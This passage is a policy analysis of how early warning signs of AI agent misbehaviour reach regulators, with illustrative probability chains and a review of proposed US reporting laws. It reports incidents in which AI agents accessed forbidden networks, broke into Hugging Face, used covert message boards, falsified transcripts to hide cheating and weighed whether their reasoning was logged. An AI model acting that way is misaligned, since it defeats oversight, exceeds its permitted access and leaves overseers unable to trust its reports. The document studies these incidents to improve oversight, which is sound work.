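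The rising curve of boundary-probing is harder to classify. OpenAI published one in August, which suggests the signal is voluntary, but it looked for the trend only because of the break-in. The score has a question mark because OpenAI now monitors training runs and might notice the next such trend in time to disclose it.

### Visibility as a chain

An assessor can make the reasoning behind a rating easier to check by splitting the path to a mandatory report into four steps:

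- Recorded and flagged: a log or monitor captures the signal and draws attention to it.
- Recognised: staff understand what it means.
- Legally reportable: the event meets a law's definition.
- Reported on time: the company files before the deadline.

The assessor estimates the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded, then multiplies the four probabilities. The values below are invented to illustrate the method, since nobody has measured the real ones.

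| Illustration | Calculation | Chance that a regulator learns of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Better recording and flagging | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 10.8% |
| A broader law | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 21.6% |
| Starting values, plus a 25% chance of outside discovery | 1 − (0.928 × 0.75) | 30.4% |

With the starting values, about one signal in 14 reaches the regulator, although three of the four steps succeed at least half the time. The broader law helps more than better recording because the legal step was the weakest. Raising the legal step from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the share of signals that reach the regulator, while raising the first step from 0.6 to 0.9 increases it by half. Even if the law covered every signal, only 24% would reach the regulator, because companies would still miss, misread or delay the others.

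The last calculation combines the two routes. The company's report fails to arrive 92.8% of the time and outsiders miss the signal 75% of the time, so both routes fail about 69.6% of the time and the regulator hears of the signal the other 30.4%.

Each signal needs its own estimates. A 25% chance of outside discovery may be too low for messages on a public wiki but is far too high for log tampering inside a company. For a trend in training, the chance that the law requires a report is close to zero, so better monitoring would lead to almost no additional mandatory reporting, though it would give the company something it could report voluntarily.

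The chain can also show where a real signal stopped. On 6 July, less than 12 hours after OpenAI brought its rebuilt package server online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI lists them in its chronology but mentions no alert, so the signal seems to have been logged without anyone being alerted to it. The alert of 27 June got further. A monitor flagged the activity and staff investigated, but they did not recognise it as a reason to stop.

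A report can be "on time" and still arrive too late to prevent anything. The weeks a company may spend confused before it recognises an incident generally do not count towards the deadline.

### Why the steps move together

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the previous steps did. An assessor is more likely to estimate each step separately, as an average over all signals, which can be badly misleading if the same factor affects several steps.

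Concealment is the most worrying example. Suppose half of all signals come from models that act openly and half from models that hide what they do. These figures are again invented:

| | Recorded and flagged | Recognised | Legally reportable | Reported on time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 17.3% |
| Concealing models | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Average of the two results | | | | | 9.4% |

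The averages for the first two steps are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the original chain. The overall result is a little better than 7.2%, but nearly all the visible signals come from the open models. A regulator most needs to hear about models that conceal their actions, but it would be 12 times less likely to hear about one of these than about an open one.

The real gap could be wider, since concealment may affect the later steps too. Staff who see only part of what happened may decide that the event does not meet the legal definition, or take longer to reach the point at which a deadline starts. Outsiders would also find less. California's law has a slightly perverse result, because deceiving the developer is the one kind of behaviour that can make a harmless event reportable, but it also makes the developer less likely to notice the event.

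So far, agents' reasoning has been fairly easy to read, but Greenblatt and colleagues quote an agent from the Hugging Face incident that wrote about whether its thoughts were being logged. A model that acted on that possibility might write down much less, which would require lower estimates for both recording and recognition.

By contrast, when an agent damages someone else's systems, staff are more likely to recognise the problem, the law is more likely to require a report, and a victim may speak up. None of this applies to a near miss, so averaging harmful incidents with near misses will make early warnings look more visible than they are.

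The same problem affects the 25% for outside discovery, which the calculation treats as independent of the company's report. If outsiders discovered every event that the company reported, the combined total would be only 25%. If they discovered only events that the company did not report, it would be 32.2%.

### What silence proves

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has had a serious signal this quarter, and then hears nothing. Using the illustrative 30.4% for both routes together, and assuming no false reports, the official can calculate how much to lower that estimate.

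Suppose that, of 1,000 companies in the same position, about 100 have had a serious signal and the regulator hears about 30 of them. The other 70 are silent, as are the 900 with nothing to report. About 70 of the 970 silent companies have therefore had a serious signal, so a company's silence lowers the chance that it has had one only from 10% to about 7%.

If the regulator relies only on mandatory reports, which have a 7.2% chance of arriving, silence lowers the figure only to about 9.3%. For silence to lower it to 1%, the regulator would have to hear of about 91% of serious signals. These numbers are also illustrative, but whatever the values, silence is reassuring only to the extent that the regulator would have heard of a serious signal if there had been one. False reports would make silence even less reassuring, because companies with nothing to report would make up a smaller share of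 the silent ones.

Several quarters in a row without a reported signal are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than they seem. If a company does not monitor its training runs, it will miss the same kind of signal every quarter, so its quarterly reports should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale can hide this problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define Level 0 by the absence of observed indications, so a regulator that could see nothing at all would be at Level 0. The rating would be easier to interpret if it included who was looking and where.

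### Mistakes an assessor is likely to make

Counting reports as events is probably the easiest mistake to make. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has one entry for the Hugging Face break-in, which had 12 reports attached when they were listed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with almost 3.4 million posts, and a first automated screening kept 183,420. A stricter AI model found credible evidence in 895 of those, and removing duplicates left the 698 incidents. An official who quoted the 183,420 posts as the number of incidents would overstate the total more than 260 times.

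An automated monitor can log a count of incidents as a new incident. The OECD's monitor did this when the Loss of Control Observatory announced its total for July, creating the entry OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry describes more than 300 incidents, so a tally of the monitor's entries would count them all again as a single incident.

Dates cause a similar problem. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that editors added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. The number that occurred in those months may be very different.

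Sources also define terms differently. According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, the Observatory counts a "loss-of-control incident" when clear evidence suggests scheming or related behaviour. That can include an agent breaking a minor rule, which is far from the disasters that most writers on loss of control have in mind. About three-quarters of the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found had the lowest qualifying score.

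Such counts still have some value as evidence. Monthly incidents in that study rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts flagged as possible scheming rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold. More talk about AI misbehaviour therefore does not easily explain the whole increase, though growth in the use of agents might.

A published framework is weak evidence of monitoring because it only sets out what a company says it will do. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no independent way to verify the accounts it receives. The state's law also expects companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, but it still monitored least where its agents set up their message boards. Better evidence would be the share of agent runs that a monitor reads, or a list of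 recent alerts with what staff did about each one.

New York's register of developers could lead to a similar error. In January, Kwon and Casper described a rule requiring large developers to file a statement with the state and renew it every two years. Officials can use the register to find out which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running internally.

Legal categories are a poor guide to danger. Snow's statement that the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold was about the law's definition, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the event was minor. He also spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their finding that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Deception of the developer is one of the law's criteria, so the public evidence on that point was incomplete when he spoke.

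Early severity ratings have the same weakness. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's first three incidents and the UK test of Mythos 5 at Level 2 of its scale. It had only the first disclosures, and it listed the wording of the test instructions among the details it still wanted. Evidence of strategic concealment is one sign of Level 4, and much of the evidence that the agents tried to hide their cheating came out three weeks later. If an official recorded the Level 2 rating in early August and never revised it, the record would reflect how much the companies had disclosed by then rather than how serious the incidents were.

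## Ways to bring earlier signals into view

Most reform proposals would legally require developers to report more. This helps only with signals that someone has already recorded and recognised, so other proposals would change which records companies keep, who investigates incidents and who can inspect a company without being invited.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Of the bills before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would impose the broadest reporting duty. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, two days before the alert at OpenAI, and has called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round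 safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. It would have to report the attempt even if nobody had been harmed.

Moran's bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly in production. California's exclusion has no such conditions. A developer whose model lied in a deception test would have to consider, under Moran's bill, whether the result suggested that the model would also lie in production.

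A separate clause covers near misses that were reasonably likely to become serious and that only an outsider or luck stopped. It does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event, but the main clause would still cover many of those cases because it requires only an attempt.

Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department could inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose fines of up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. It would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. But the department would first have up to 180 days to decide which models the bill covered. Even if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, OpenAI's models might not have come under it until late December.

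In July, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* had one sponsor and was before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, 2026). It had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, stays closer to the state laws. It keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for unauthorised access to a model's weights. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to a new under secretary at Commerce. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent its staff caught on another server was never out of control. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in September.

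### Internal models and the records they leave

The FRONTIER Act would also give federal officials regular information about internal use. Large developers would send the under secretary the kind of risk summaries they already send to California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would assess risks that include those from internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. Each report would have to describe any important limits on what the verifier saw.

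This could move internal signals out of the "voluntary" category, because an outsider with a duty to report could see them. But it would be slow: OpenAI's agents went from their first stray file to the Hugging Face break-in in 82 days, so the whole sequence could have happened between two reports.

Verifiers and investigators also need records to examine. Moran's bill would let Commerce demand records but would not require developers to create or keep them. A preservation rule could require companies to keep agents' transcripts for a fixed period, store a copy that agents cannot change, and delete nothing connected to an alert until the investigation ends. This would strengthen the first step of a signal's path and let people return to the data to correct later mistakes.

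The summer's incidents are a reason to keep transcripts for at least a year. Anthropic did not find its fourth break-in, from January, until August, so a six-month retention limit could have erased the record of it. The company searched 481 million transcripts, which suggests that keeping and searching records on this scale is practical.

Nolan reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the Hugging Face inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI kept a copy of the package server's storage before rebuilding it, but the investigators saw almost nothing from before the rebuild. A preservation rule would therefore need to specify who can see the records as well as how long a company must keep them.

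### Finding out why it happened

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

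METR suggests ablation tests, in addition to access to models, staff and training data. Researchers would train the model again without part of its training data and see whether a behaviour disappeared. The result would be better evidence of the behaviour's cause than the model's own explanation, but retraining a frontier model could be very expensive.

An investigation can help staff recognise the next warning signal, but it begins after an incident, so it cannot reveal the first signal any earlier. If someone had traced the May message board to its cause, the responders in June might not have treated the new one as a side effect of a hacking test.

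The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of METR's proposal because its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the access of groups like METR is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that the groups have to protect that access. A law could reduce this problem by letting a regulator choose the investigators and set the scope. Moran's bill does not do this, because its investigative powers exist to enforce the reporting duty.

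### Examiners who do not need an invitation

Senators have discussed a proposed "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test AI companies' products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

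Auditors with standing access could catch a signal that staff had misread. An auditor who saw the alert log on 27 June could have asked why the test was still running. An auditor who could test only finished products would have missed the signal, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Negotiators on the proposal were also considering a provision that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on the wording, officials might gain auditors in Washington but lose the incident reports that go to California.

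The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety involved the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and nobody had introduced a bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). President Trump had said two weeks earlier that existing powers were adequate. In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

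### What companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled. Fischer and Presta count four layers of controls and audits in it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

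The accord could improve the early steps, since better monitoring would record more and an outside auditor may recognise what staff have missed. It does little for the last two steps, because the audit reports go to the company's own board.

OpenAI's disclosure framework, which it promised after the German wiki story and published on 16 September, deals with those last steps. OpenAI said beforehand that the framework would cover misalignment incidents that surface in training, evaluation and deployment. That scope is wider than that of any law now in force and includes the stages at which the summer's earliest signals appeared. But OpenAI can change the framework at any time, and no other company has to follow it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that expanding the law would be "a more durable solution".

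The wiki case shows why he might think so. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the allegation about executives.

| Measure | Binding? | Covers signals without harm? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | If enacted | Yes, including attempts to evade oversight | In a House committee |
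| FRONTIER Act | If enacted | Some, including loss of control and access to weights | In House committees |
| Senate "duty of care" | If enacted | Unclear | Talks stalled; no bill by 29 September |
| White House accord | No | Companies monitor, but need not tell a regulator | Signed 29 September |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | No | Yes, according to OpenAI's stated plan | Published 16 September |

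### A near-miss rule, tested on 27 June

A narrower rule than Moran's could still catch the most important signals. It might read as follows.

A frontier developer must report to the Commerce Department's CAISSI within 72 hours after any employee or contractor learns that a model in training, testing or internal use has:

- entered a computer, account or network outside those set aside for its task;
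- exchanged information with other agents through a channel the developer had not approved; or
- changed or deleted a record that people or monitors use to oversee it.

The duty applies whether or not anyone was harmed and whatever the purpose of the test. One report can cover a whole test run. Failed attempts go into a monthly count.

The trigger depends on where the agent went and what it did, so staff do not have to judge its motives or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. CAISSI is a suitable recipient because it already tests models and does not punish developers.

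On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found agents using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. Either finding would have triggered the rule, and the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A seven-day deadline would have fallen on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face.

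It is less certain that Moran's bill would have required a report. OpenAI could have argued that no report was due because the hacking test was designed to elicit unauthorised access and the research model was not in production. The better reading is that the test was designed to elicit attacks on its assigned targets, not on OpenAI's own network. On-call staff might not have reached that conclusion within a week, however.

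The draft rule might have produced an even earlier report. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, so the first deadline would have fallen in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

A report would not have stopped the test, because CAISSI has no power to order a halt. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down dangerous models. A three-line notice about a network scan probably would not have led to such an order.

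The more likely benefit of a federal filing was inside OpenAI, where the person preparing it would probably have told the leaders of the response about the message board before tests resumed on 7 July. CAISSI could also have called to ask whether the agents still had a way out.

### Too many reports, or too much in them

A broad reporting duty could send officials too many reports of minor problems. OpenAI's monitor flagged almost 14% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks, nearly all for minor problems, and Moran's main clause sets no minimum severity. But the bill tells Commerce to limit unnecessary burdens, and Moran's office says the department would consult developers on the thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The draft rule relies on its monthly count instead. If the company told CAISSI whenever it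 changed its detector or its tasks, that count could also reveal a rise in boundary-probing during training, which a report on a single incident would not show.

Reports could also help attackers. A description of how an agent left its sandbox may reveal an unrepaired flaw, and a government database of such descriptions would be a target for thieves. Cybersecurity researchers partly address this problem by usually giving a flaw's owner time to fix it before they publish the details. An early notice needs to include what the agent reached and when, but the technical explanation can wait until after the repair. Moran's bill would also exempt reports from public-records laws, though the public would then learn little from them.

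### Liability and the lesson from aviation

A company that searches its records may find incidents that expose it to lawsuits, so it has a reason not to look. Moran's bill tries to remove that reason. It would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar governments from using the information to regulate or penalise that developer. Officials could still act on an immediate danger or punish a failure to report, and victims could sue using evidence they had obtained independently.

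This protection may be too generous. If ten reports showed that a company's sandboxes leaked, officials might be unable to use those reports to impose stricter rules on it. The protection also doesn't require anyone to look for problems, so a reporting law needs to be paired with a monitoring requirement.

Aviation offers the best-known case for protecting people who report safety problems. In 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain near Washington after misunderstanding an approach to Dulles airport. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten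 days, but these protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

The warning that stayed inside United resembles the message board that stayed inside OpenAI, but aviation differs from AI development in several ways. Pilots have a reason to report their mistakes first because others, such as air traffic controllers, often witness them, whereas an AI developer's internal near miss may have no witnesses. NASA can keep a report anonymous because it could have come from any of thousands of crews, but a reader could easily guess which of a handful of frontier developers had filed one. Some aviation reports are also mandatory, since operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt.

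NASA's system protects individuals, so it may be a better model for engineers than for companies. Under a similar system, an on-call engineer who had let a test continue could admit the mistake without losing their job. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents and raises the question of where a whistleblower would go. The hub could take accounts from individuals while the company had a separate duty to report, but a voluntary hub alone would let the developer stay silent.

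### Who would read the reports?

None of these measures works if the recipient lacks the staff to read the reports. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unopened for almost 36 hours, nearly half of a 72-hour deadline. An unread report may even do harm, because the company can later say truthfully that it told the government.

The FRONTIER Act would give some of the work to licensed verifiers, who would need technical staff of their own. Developers would hire the verifiers, so the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and lets the under secretary revoke a verifier's licence. But verifiers who report twice a year cannot respond to an urgent notice. To handle those notices, CAISSI would need people on call who understand agents, and a direct line to whoever at the developer can stop a test.
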